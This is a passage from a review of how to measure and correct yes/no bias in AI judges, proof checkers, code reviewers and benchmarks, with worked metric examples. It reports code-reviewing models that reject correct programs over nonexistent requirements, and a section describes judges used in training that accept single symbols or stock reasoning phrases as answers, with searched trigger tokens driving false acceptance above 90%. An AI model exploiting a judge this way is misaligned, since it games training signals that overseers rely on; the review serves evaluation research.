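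The last row of the table shows that an evaluator may do better by using the human labels to score the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better. If its recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited judged answers and a true rate near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons. The correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's results on Chatbot Arena, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

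Bad answers can also be hard to find for the calibration sample. If 7.6% of answers are bad, as in Jain's data, people would have to label about 1,300 answers to find 100 bad ones. Lee's team gives a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between bad and good answers. For a judge that makes few errors, the best ratio of bad to good answers is about (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − s)/(1 − r)], so a judge that is weak at rejecting bad answers needs more of them in the sample.

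The calibration sample doesn't need the same share of good answers as the new test, because the formula takes only r and s from it. A simpler method, the basic form of prediction-powered inference, measures how much the judge overestimates the share of good answers in the calibration sample and subtracts that amount from the new result. For the first judge, a sample with 80% good answers would show an overestimate of 11.8 points. If a model's true rate is 60%, the judge measures 87.6%, and subtracting 11.8 points gives 75.8%. Lee's method gives 60%, but it also fails if r or s changes, for example because the new answers are longer. In that case, the team suggests correcting long and short answers separately.

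Jain and colleagues use the same relationship in a regression that covers many judges and models. From 196 measured pass rates, they estimate 42 unknowns: each of the 14 models' true share of valid comments, and its recall and specificity as a judge. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. The pass rates alone don't determine the unknowns, because stretching or shifting all the true shares and adjusting the judges' rates to compensate gives the same pass rates. Human labels for a few models remove this ambiguity.

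| Method | Error with missing votes | Error after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points | not given |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four judges | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 points | little change |

The regression's 1.2-point error is an average over six tests, each of which used five of the six labelled models for calibration and the sixth for testing. The other errors are the largest across several models, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, when calibrated on at least four labelled models, the regression beat the best vote whichever models the team chose.

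The regression also assumes that a judge has the same recall and specificity for every model, which is at best roughly true. If the veto had matched its average recall and specificity on GPT-4's comments, it would have overestimated the share that were valid by 5.4 points, but its largest actual error was 2.8 points.

### Choosing a judge

Collot and colleagues argue that developers who want to compare models should choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's index, so this judge shrinks the measured differences between models least. The choice also doesn't depend on how many bad answers the labelled set contains or on which class counts as positive.

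Their first example is the pair of safety judges described earlier. The judge that flagged fewer answers scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the other scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%. In their second example, 20% of the cases are positive. One judge has a recall of 25% and a specificity of 97.5%, and the other has 20% and 100%. The second judge's accuracy is one point higher, but its balanced accuracy is about one point lower.

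Collot's team treats the judge chosen by balanced accuracy as the right one in both examples, but that choice is doubtful in the second, even for comparing models. A judge with fewer false alarms can give a measured rate that varies less from sample to sample. Suppose two models show the behaviour in 10% and 30% of their answers. The first judge would measure 4.75% and 9.25%, and the second 2% and 6%. The gap is slightly smaller with the second judge, but there is much less random variation, so detecting the difference equally reliably would take about a third more answers with the first judge. In the safety example, the two judges would be almost equally good at comparing models with 5% and 15% unsafe answers.

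A simulation supports balanced accuracy as a general rule for choosing a judge. In each of 100,000 scenarios, Collot and colleagues generated three judges with random error rates and five models that showed an unwanted behaviour in 1% to 50% of their answers. They defined the best judge as the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order.

| Score used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
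|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

About half of the simulated judges were worse than chance, because their recall and false-positive rates were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A developer choosing among reasonable judges may see smaller differences between the scores.

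Balanced accuracy is a weaker guide when a judge's output determines what happens to individual answers. Suppose a school uses a judge to filter 1,000 comments before students see them, and 924 are valid. A judge with 96% recall and 25% specificity would block 37 valid comments and let through 57 invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would block about 150 valid comments and let through 35 invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy is eight points higher, but it blocks 113 more valid comments in order to stop 22 more invalid ones. The school should prefer it only if showing a student an invalid comment is more than about five times as harmful as withholding a valid one. Collot and colleagues accept that some uses need a different priority, such as very high recall on safety violations, and advise checking both error rates.

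### Checking mathematical proofs

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models judging proofs often accept flawed ones, but a strict prompt can make them reject correct ones instead. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models on proofs for Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded the proofs, and in two of the three sets a proof counted as correct only if it had a perfect score. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

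The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often than the two larger ones, by an average of 13.3 points, but the two groups rejected correct proofs at similar rates, with an average difference of 1.1 points. In some cases, a small model repeated the flawed step and approved it. In others, it supplied a missing argument and credited the proof with it.

With a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik's team got better results by combining 12 checks with specialised prompts and accepting a proof if at least eight approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set from 75.5% to 85.2%. Like Jain's veto, the rule lets a minority of five checks reject a proof, but the prompts target different kinds of error. Across the open-weight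 models, the method reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

Two smaller sets of results also contain both kinds of error. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines 17 cases where its proof checker disagreed with GPT-5.4. The checker was wrong in 13, and in 10 of these it had accepted a solution with an important step missing. Errors that both models made would not appear in this sample. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) covers 10 invalid and 11 valid research-level proofs. The standard systems approved invalid proofs and also raised pedantic objections to valid ones. An agent that checked each step separately caught all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones. It did not approve the other three because they left conventions unstated.

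### Code reviewers that reject too much

Research on code has mostly reported the opposite bias. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models frequently judged correct programs as failing their requirements. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen sorted such rejections by the reason the model gave. Some models cited a nonexistent requirement, rejected code over extreme inputs that the task didn't mention, or treated slow code as wrong.

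Much of the apparent strictness may come from faulty labels. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs that the original labels marked as correct. The corresponding average in the original study was 60.7%. Farrag then audited the labels and found that the published test code for one of the benchmarks never ran its own checks. Further testing exposed real defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. With these problems resolved, the results were as follows:

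| What the model had to return | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 5.9% | 0.8% |

These reviewers lean only slightly towards rejection, but when bugs are rare, even a slight lean can make many of their rejections wrong. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, a reviewer that returns only a verdict rejects about 9.9 buggy programs and 3.3 correct ones, so a quarter of its rejections are wrong. Asking for an explanation and a fix adds about two wrong rejections. However, 93.1% of the fixes for correctly rejected programs passed the tests, so a developer may accept the extra false alarms if they are quick to check.

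Some models that review code remain much stricter. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 test in which 12 models reviewed correct and buggy hardware designs. The models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct designs, and 11 of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

The contrast with Jain's judges may arise because Farrag's models are newer, or because a bug that changes what a short program does is easier to confirm than a flaw in a plausible comment. No study has given the same judges both tasks, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

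### Answers that exploit the judge

A judge's specificity can be much higher on ordinary wrong answers than on wrong answers designed to pass. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a judge's verdicts help train another model, because that model can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Thakur's team saw an early sign of the problem when some judges marked "Yes" and "Sure" as correct answers to quiz questions.

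*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges used in training, concludes that they tend to accept too much. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But AceMath-7B-RM erred in the other direction in another test, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Wrong acceptances rose sharply when the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock phrase that opens a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for tokens that trigger wrong acceptances, the rate rose above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this result as an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer produced rates of 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based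 judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based ones.

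## Question sets on which a constant answer fails

A test designer can ensure that constant answers earn no credit by pairing the questions. Each item has one version whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always says yes gets one question in every pair right, so its accuracy is 50% but its paired score is 0. A model that guesses at random gets both right about a quarter of the time.

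Paired scoring predates chatbots. *COM2SENSE* (2021) used it to test models on pairs of true and false sentences about everyday life. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) used it with near-identical sentences in which a pronoun refers to different things. The gap between paired scores and ordinary accuracy was smaller for people than for the models.

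### How low and how high a paired score can be

A model can answer both questions of a pair correctly, answer both wrongly, say yes to both or say no to both. Let R, W, Y and N be the shares of pairs with each result. The model gets the positive case right when it answers both correctly or says yes to both, so recall is r = R + Y. In the same way, specificity is s = R + N. The four shares add up to 1, which gives

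r + s − 1 = R − W, or R = (r + s − 1) + W.

The paired score, R, is therefore Youden's J plus the share of pairs in which the model gets both answers wrong. R can't be lower than J or zero, and it can't be higher than the smaller of r and s, because a pair counts only if both answers are right. The range is 50% to 55% for Model A and 50% to 75% for Model B.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Yes to both | No to both |
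|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, lowest score | 50% | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| Model A, highest score | 55% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B, lowest score | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Model B, highest score | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

If neither model ever answers both questions in a pair wrong, they tie at 50%. Otherwise, A can score higher than B, 55% to 50%. If a model's two answers in a pair are statistically independent, its score is r × s, which is 52.3% for A and 56.3% for B. A paired score therefore exposes a constant answer but may not distinguish a moderate lean from no lean. The last two columns do distinguish them, because Y − N equals r − s.

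A paired score far below what independent answers would give is a sign that a model gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), models had to pick the value that was currently valid in a conversation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 43.4% of the items right, but it got both items right in only 2.7% of the pairs. Independent answers would have given about 19%.

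Pairing has this effect only if the two correct answers differ. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) asked yes/no questions about who stands in front of whom in a line, and reworded each problem without changing its answer. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 73.1%, but it got both wordings right in only 56.8% of pairs, which shows that it was inconsistent. A model that always said yes would have got both wordings right in half of the pairs, so 56.8% is much less impressive than it would be on pairs with opposite answers.

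### Two questions about a picture, or two pictures for a question

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests vision-language models with two questions about each picture, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Its "accuracy+" score is the percentage of pictures for which a model answers both questions correctly. On counting, position and colour, PandaGPT had an accuracy of 50% and an accuracy+ of 0%. It got exactly one question right for every picture, as a model would if it gave the same answer to both questions.

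The two scores can rank models differently. On the position questions, GPT-4V had the higher accuracy (65% against 60% for GIT2), but GIT2 had the higher accuracy+ (36.7% against 30%). The formula above implies that GIT2 got both questions wrong on five of the 30 pictures, while GPT-4V did so on none. GIT2's lead on accuracy+ is only two pictures, too few to mean much.

For each of the 14 subtasks, the published MME score adds accuracy and accuracy+, for a maximum of 200. A constant answer scores zero on accuracy+ but gets 50 points on the sum, compared with the 75 expected from coin-flipping. The sum also doesn't show the two parts separately, so a score of 130 could come from any accuracy from 65% to 77%. Chen and colleagues use the sum as their main measure when they test their masking method on four of the subtasks.

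The two questions about an MME picture differ in wording, so a model might guess which claim is more plausible without looking at the picture. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the question and changed the picture, much as Zhang's team had done with clip art. Experts edited 181 images by flipping them, altering the text in them or swapping parts. On one map, they swapped Delaware and Arizona, so that a model relying on remembered US geography would name the wrong state as the farthest north.

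Under HallusionBench's "question pair accuracy", a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly for every version of the picture. The 1,129 questions form 455 groups averaging about 2.5 versions each, so random guessing scored 15.6% rather than the 25% expected with two versions per group. GPT-4 marked the answers used in the table, and the last column is the model's yes-rate minus the share of questions whose correct answer is yes.

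| Model | Accuracy | Question pair accuracy | Surplus of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 65.3% | 28.8% | +6 points |
| Claude 3 | 56.9% | 21.8% | +6 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.9% | 10.5% | +26 points |
| InstructBLIP | 45.3% | 9.5% | −13 points |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.9% | 7.7% | −2 points |
| Random guessing | 46.0% | 15.6% | +8 points |

In this comparison of older models, LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better than guessing on single questions and clearly worse on groups, which Guan and colleagues attribute to its tendency to say "yes". But a low paired score alone doesn't reveal a yes-bias, because InstructBLIP scored about as low while leaning towards "no", and Gemini Pro Vision scored even lower with almost no lean either way.

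Later papers don't always report the paired score prominently. In their main HallusionBench table, Lin and colleagues give only accuracy over all questions, which their method raises from 46.9% to 49.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Random guessing scored 46.0%, so a reader would want to know whether the model got more groups right or only shifted its answers.

NaturalBench pairs questions as well as images. *VaPR* (2025) used it to test versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL before and after further training. The original models favoured "yes", while the retrained ones answered "no" more often than "yes", especially a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The paper attributes this change to better perception and reasoning. But if half of the correct answers are "yes", answering "no" more often is also a bias.

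### Inferences and their negations

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, by Hasan, Greff and Grissom, applies a similar design to text. Its 14,320 prompts test whether models can reason with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the question is "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The answer is yes. The matching prompt uses "Is it false that...?" instead, so the answer is no. Other prompts test invalid inferences, such as from "might" to "probably". For these, the answer key has no for the "true" question and yes for the "false" question.

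The benchmark's main score is its floor, the lower of a model's accuracies on yes questions and no questions. A constant answer scores 0, as it would on a paired score, which counts a pair only if the model answers both questions correctly. The floor doesn't have this requirement, so coin-flipping gets a floor of 50%, compared with a paired score of 25%. The floor is the highest paired score that the two accuracies allow.

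Only nine of the models had a floor above 50%. Fifteen of the 29 leaned towards yes and 14 towards no. The direction varied even within the Qwen 3 family, where the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions leaned towards no and the 8-billion-parameter version leaned towards yes. The models answered without written reasoning wherever the settings allowed, so the results don't show what they can do when they reason first. The table gives six of the models, and its last column is the floor for questions without negation, calculated from the published accuracies.

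| Model | Accuracy on yes questions | Accuracy on no questions | Floor without negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 87.1% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | 64.2% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.0% | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 28.7% | 88.6% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.8% | 21.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93.8% | 9.5% | 3.0% |

Hasan and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't depend on negation, because leaving out the negated questions only raises the number of models with a floor above 50% from nine to ten. Their conclusion is convincing for the most biased models, such as Qwen3 0.6B, which accepted 97% of the invalid inferences. But it doesn't hold for Gemma 4 31B and Opus 4.7, whose floors rise by 30 points without the negated questions.

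Some of the negated questions have doubtful answers. If Savir might be at the party, it doesn't follow that he probably will be, so the answer to "Is it true that it is probable...?" is no. The answer key lists yes for "Is it false that it is probable...?", but the premise doesn't establish that this is false either, so a careful reader could answer no to both. Asking whether it is "valid" or "invalid" to conclude something avoids this problem, and with that wording Gemma 4 31B's accuracy was 100%, to two decimals.

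Small changes in the wording of the negation also affect accuracy. Across the models, accuracy was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its yes-rate rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, so a yes may mean that the statement is correct, but it would be an error under the answer key.

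### Opposites without negation

A comparison can be reversed without using a negative word. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, built 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They discarded any pair for which answering yes to both questions, or no to both, might be defensible. Fifteen chatbots and one model without chat training answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

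When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200, correctly citing the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of these incorrect answers, it gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

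The study reports the share of question pairs that meet three conditions, rather than a paired score. The model's accuracy on the two questions must differ by at least 50 points, the model must lean towards yes or no on similar questions, and it must do worse on the question whose correct answer goes against that lean. The share ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. A model can contradict itself on many more pairs than this, because the conditions exclude pairs with a smaller accuracy gap. Letting models answer "N/A" lowered the share slightly for most of them, so being forced to choose was not the main cause.

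*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) offers a way to measure the difficulty of negation itself. Its main test describes two possible outcomes in positive terms, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". Another test replaces the second statement with a negation of the first, "the token is not red". In both tests, the model gives a probability for each statement, and the two should add up to 1. If they do for "red" and "blue" but not for "red" and "not red", negation is the likely cause of the error.

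An evaluator can measure a lean on such pairs without an answer key. If exactly one of two claims is true, accepting both must be a mistake. The share of pairs in which the model accepts both claims, minus the share in which it rejects both, still equals r − s, although J remains unknown. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses this fact to count the pairs on which two models both accept both claims. It builds its pairs from existing datasets and notes that some are weaker evidence of understanding than others. For example, "positive" and "negative" are opposites for film reviews only because the dataset allows no third label. A single reversed pair also can't separate the effects of word, position and verdict that *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measures.

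### Writing the false half

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical statements. They tested it on 200 pairs, each with a true statement based on a research paper and an altered, false version. The model rejected 79% of the false statements (its specificity) but also 51.5% of the true ones, which gives a recall of 48.5%. Its paired score, the share of pairs in which it judges both statements correctly, must therefore lie between 27.5% and 48.5%.

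According to the paper, the model gave different verdicts to the two statements in 41% of the pairs and was right about both in 84.1% of those, which gives a paired score of about 34.5%. It got both statements wrong in another 6.5% of the pairs and gave both the same verdict in the remaining 59%.

The paper's own "pairwise score" is much higher, at 64.0%, because it gives half credit when the two verdicts are the same. Half credit defeats the purpose of pairing, because a constant answer again gets 50%. Adding half the share of pairs with one correct verdict to R gives ordinary accuracy, which was 63.75%.

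The result of a paired test also depends on how the designer makes the false statements. Cheng and colleagues warn that when a language model alters true statements without constraints, some versions are so crude that superficial clues reveal them as false, and others are malformed rather than false. Their generator is designed to change the truth of a statement and as little else as possible.

Crude falsehoods would make a model like A look better than it is. If it rejected 90% of them, its paired score would be between 85% and 90%, even if it still accepted 45% of plausible false claims. The image models similarly rejected random absent objects more easily than likely ones. Even well-made alterations may differ from the mistakes that people and models make on their own, so a high paired score doesn't guarantee that a model will catch those mistakes.

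Labelling errors can lower the paired score of a truthful model. If POPE's positive and negative cases formed pairs, the wrong labels that Neuhaus and Hein found (9.3% of the yes labels and 1.7% of the no labels) would limit such a model's paired score to between 89.0% and 90.7%, and the model would appear biased towards no. When the designer derives one label from the other, as with "bigger" and "smaller", a mistake reverses both labels, so a truthful model gets the pair wrong but doesn't appear biased. Ambiguous pairs are more misleading, because a model that reasonably says no to both halves appears biased.

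### Choosing between two statements

An evaluator can instead show the model both statements at once and ask which is true. The model then picks the statement it has more evidence for, so it doesn't need a threshold for saying yes. Assuming bell curves with equal spread, the share of correct choices equals the AUC, which is 89% for Model A and 83% for Model B.

If the models are more like the students who copied half of their answers, knowing the answer for either statement in a pair is enough to choose correctly. When the copied answers are spread at random, a student has copied at least one of the two answers in 75% of pairs and guesses on the rest, so A and B both score 87.5%.

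But a good score on such choices doesn't show that a model rejects false claims. Model A could choose correctly in 89% of pairs and still accept 45% of the false claims when given each one alone. Villuri's small Qwen model answered yes to every logic problem despite an AUC of 0.89. A fact checker usually receives a claim without its true counterpart, so testing single claims is closer to that use. Leivada's team made a similar objection in the dispute over grammar.

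Comparing separate scores also removes the effect of a general shift in leniency. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges scored responses in several languages. Their scores shifted with the language, but the share of pairs in which they scored the better response at least as high as the worse one changed much less. However, this measure counts ties as correct. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 100%, so a constant answer does even better on this measure than on ordinary accuracy.

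In a forced choice, a model can give a constant answer by always picking the first option. This scores 50% if the true statement comes first half of the time. It scores 0 if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders and gives credit only when the model picks the true statement both times. Under this scoring rule, the earlier bounds apply to the model's accuracy in each order. If it is right for 90% of pairs when the true statement comes first and 60% when it comes second, it will be right in both orders for 50% to 60% of pairs.

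## What to report, and what a reader can learn from a published score

A reader usually has to judge a model from one or two summary scores chosen by the evaluators. That choice can change which model ranks first, and evaluators seldom explain it.

### How evaluators choose a metric

Macro-F1 was the most common metric in the 42 competition papers that Opitz surveyed. Of these papers, 31 gave no reason for their metric or only a stock phrase such as "As is standard", six gave a weak reason, and five gave a sensible one. A typical weak reason was that the labels were imbalanced, which doesn't explain how the metric handles the imbalance.

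Guillou, Stymne and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 WMT Shared Task on Cross-lingual Pronoun Prediction*, explain why they replaced macro-F1 with macro recall, the mean of the recall for each class. A system that always gives the same answer has a macro recall of 1 divided by the number of classes, however many cases each class has, so a reader can see at once how far a score is above that level.

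Evaluators who use other metrics can publish the score a system would get by always giving the same answer. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) does this for a test with three possible verdicts on scientific claims. Always answering "Not Enough Evidence" gives 50.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.22. One of the systems tested had a higher macro-F1 than this, 0.32, but a lower accuracy, 37.4%.

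### Five properties of a metric

Opitz tests the common metrics for five properties:

- A correct answer never lowers the score, and a wrong one never raises it.
- The score can respond differently to errors in different classes.
- The score is an average of one score per class.
- The score stays the same when the share of each class changes but the model's behaviour within each class doesn't.
- Rules that ignore the question can't score above a known level, which depends only on the number of classes.

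Macro recall has all five. With two classes, it equals balanced accuracy. Doubling the number of false claims doubles both the number rejected and the total, so specificity doesn't change. Answering yes to a random share q of the questions gives an expected recall of q and an expected specificity of 1 − q, which average 50% for any q.

Macro-F1 changes with the share of true claims, even when a model's recall and specificity stay the same. On a balanced set, Model A (95% recall, 55% specificity) has a macro-F1 of 74.0% and Model B (75% on both) has 75.0%. If only 10% of the claims are true, the scores fall to 51.2% and 60.9%. Balanced accuracy is 75% for both models on both sets.

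Opitz also rates the Matthews correlation and kappa lower because an extra error can raise them. This hardly matters for yes/no tests, because with two classes an extra error can't raise the Matthews correlation, and it can raise kappa only if the model does worse than chance.

A metric can have all five properties and still hide a lean, as balanced accuracy does when it gives A and B the same score. Opitz gives a real example from a competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Two systems tied for first on macro recall with 68.1%, and one of them had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes. Another system scored 66.9%, with more even recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. The harmonic mean of the recalls, which also has all five properties, ranks this system first.

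### Which score suits which use

Someone who needs to know whether a model rejects false claims should look at specificity alongside recall. The pair holds more information than a single score. Even Chicco and colleagues, who favour a single score, the Matthews correlation, write that recall and specificity "describe the classifier completely". But a competition or leaderboard has to rank models, and two numbers often give no clear ranking because one model has higher recall and another has higher specificity.

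Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue for using the Matthews correlation when reporting a single score, because it is high only if a model does well in all four cells of the table of outcomes. The later paper by Chicco and colleagues also argues for it over balanced accuracy. A user may care about recall, specificity, and how often the model's yes answers and its no answers are right. Of the summary scores Chicco and colleagues compare, only a high Matthews correlation guarantees that all four rates are high.

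In one published example, a model accepts 90,000 of 100,000 positive cases and rejects 9 of 10 negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but only 9 of its 10,009 "no" answers are correct. Anyone planning to rely on those answers could see the problem from the Matthews correlation, which is 0.03.

On a balanced set, this advantage largely disappears, because high recall and high specificity together already make both yes and no answers reliable. The score also depends on the share of positive cases, so Chicco and colleagues advise against comparing it across sets where that share differs. The measure is suitable when the test's share of positive cases matches the intended use and the user will rely on both yes and no answers.

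F1 suits search because it ignores the millions of irrelevant documents that a search engine correctly leaves out. Counting them would make almost any engine look excellent. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* makes a similar case for F1 in prenatal screening for trisomy, a rare chromosomal condition. Standard screening missed many affected pregnancies but still had high accuracy because most pregnancies were unaffected.

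On a balanced set, a model with 95% recall has a precision of at least 48.7% and an F1 of at least 64.4%, even if it accepts every false claim. F1 therefore offers much less protection against yes-bias than it seems to, despite another common argument for it, repeated in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), that it becomes low whenever precision or recall is low.

F1 isn't always the right metric even when positives are rare. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares hypothetical cancer tests in a group of patients, 20% of whom have cancer. A test with 60% recall and 90% specificity has an F1 of 60%, and one with 99% recall and 47% specificity has an F1 of 48%. A doctor willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer should prefer the second test.

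Assel and Vickers recommend net benefit, which includes the cost of each error:

net benefit = TP/N − w × FP/N,

where N is the number of cases and w is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. For a doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, w is 1/9, and the more sensitive test wins by 0.151 to 0.111. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) takes a similar position against the Matthews correlation, preferring the expected cost of a model's errors.

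On the balanced set, Model A has the higher net benefit if w is below 1, and Model B does if w is above 1. If only 10% of claims are true, A is better only if w is below 1/9. An evaluator who knows how people will use the model can use this to choose between A and B. A general-purpose test has no single w, which is a good reason to publish both rates and let readers apply their own w.

### Opposite failures with similar macro-F1

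A low macro-F1 tells a reader little about how a model fails, as *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study trained models on transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline to answer two yes/no questions, one about less severe suicidal thoughts ("at risk") and one about more severe ones ("high risk"). Some models gave the same answer to every call or nearly every call. The counts below follow from the published scores.

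| Model | Question | Positive calls flagged | Negative calls cleared | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | High risk | 0 of 18 | 42 of 42 | 70.0% | 41.2% |
| CAMeLBERT-DA | At risk | 39 of 39 | 1 of 36 | 53.3% | 37.2% |
| Multilingual BERT | At risk | 39 of 39 | 0 of 36 | 52.0% | 34.2% |
| MARBERT | At risk | 38 of 39 | 0 of 36 | 50.7% | 33.6% |

Qwen would have missed every high-risk caller, while the other three models would have sent almost every call for review. All four have a macro-F1 between 33% and 42%.

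The comparison mixes two questions with different shares of positive calls. On the at-risk question, where 52% of the test calls are positive, the two failures would score even closer together, with a macro-F1 of 34.2% for always answering yes and 32.4% for always answering no. On the high-risk question, where 30% are positive, the scores would be 23.1% and 41.2%, so a reader who knew the share could tell the two failures apart.

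Ma and colleagues recommend reporting positive-class recall and the area under the precision-recall curve alongside macro-F1. Recall does separate the two failures, but Multilingual BERT's recall is 100% even though it classified every negative case as positive. Specificity, which they report for their main models, reveals this error.

### How many negative cases a test needs

A specificity measured on a small set is only a rough estimate. If a model rejects a share s of m independent false claims, the 95% interval extends about

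1.96 × √[s(1 − s)/m]

in each direction. For Model A's 55% on 100 false claims, that is 9.8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where its interval has almost no width. Ma's team uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. Their best model on English translations flagged 16 of the 18 high-risk calls, and their best model on the Arabic originals flagged 12. The intervals are 67% to 97% and 44% to 84%, so the test can't show which model catches more.

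A perfect score should be reported with an interval too. In *VeriFin* (2026), a system that checks financial answers accepted no wrong ones in any of 18 settings. The interval for its precision was 69.2% to 100% with ten accepted answers and 99.3% to 100% with 560. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives an interval of about 16 points for Jev's accuracy on 116 prompts, and one of 2 points for its balanced accuracy on 29,320 claims.

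The gap between recall and specificity is less certain than either rate, because it includes the sampling error of both. With 100 cases of each kind, Model A's 40-point gap has a margin of about 11 points, so its yes-bias is clear. A smaller gap requires more cases. If a model's recall were 77.5% and its specificity 72.5%, an evaluator would need about 570 cases of each kind to bring the margin down to 5 points, the size of the gap, and about twice as many to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

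These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Several questions about one picture, or repeated answers to one question, add less information than the same number of independent questions.

### What a report should contain

The table shows what evaluators should publish, filled in for Model A. The model, the readout and the source of the false claims are all invented.

| Item | Model A |
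|---|---|
| Recall, with interval | 95% (89% to 98%), 100 true claims |
| Specificity, with interval | 55% (45% to 64%), 100 false claims |
| Yes-rate | 70%, where 50% of claims are true |
| Always-yes scores | Accuracy 50%, F1 66.7%, macro-F1 33.3% |
| Always-no scores | Accuracy 50%, F1 0%, macro-F1 33.3% |
| Macro-F1 and its formula | 74.0%, mean of the F1 for yes and the F1 for no |
| Readout | First "yes" or "no" in the written answer; no unreadable answers |
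| Source of the false claims | A person changed one fact in each of 100 other true claims |

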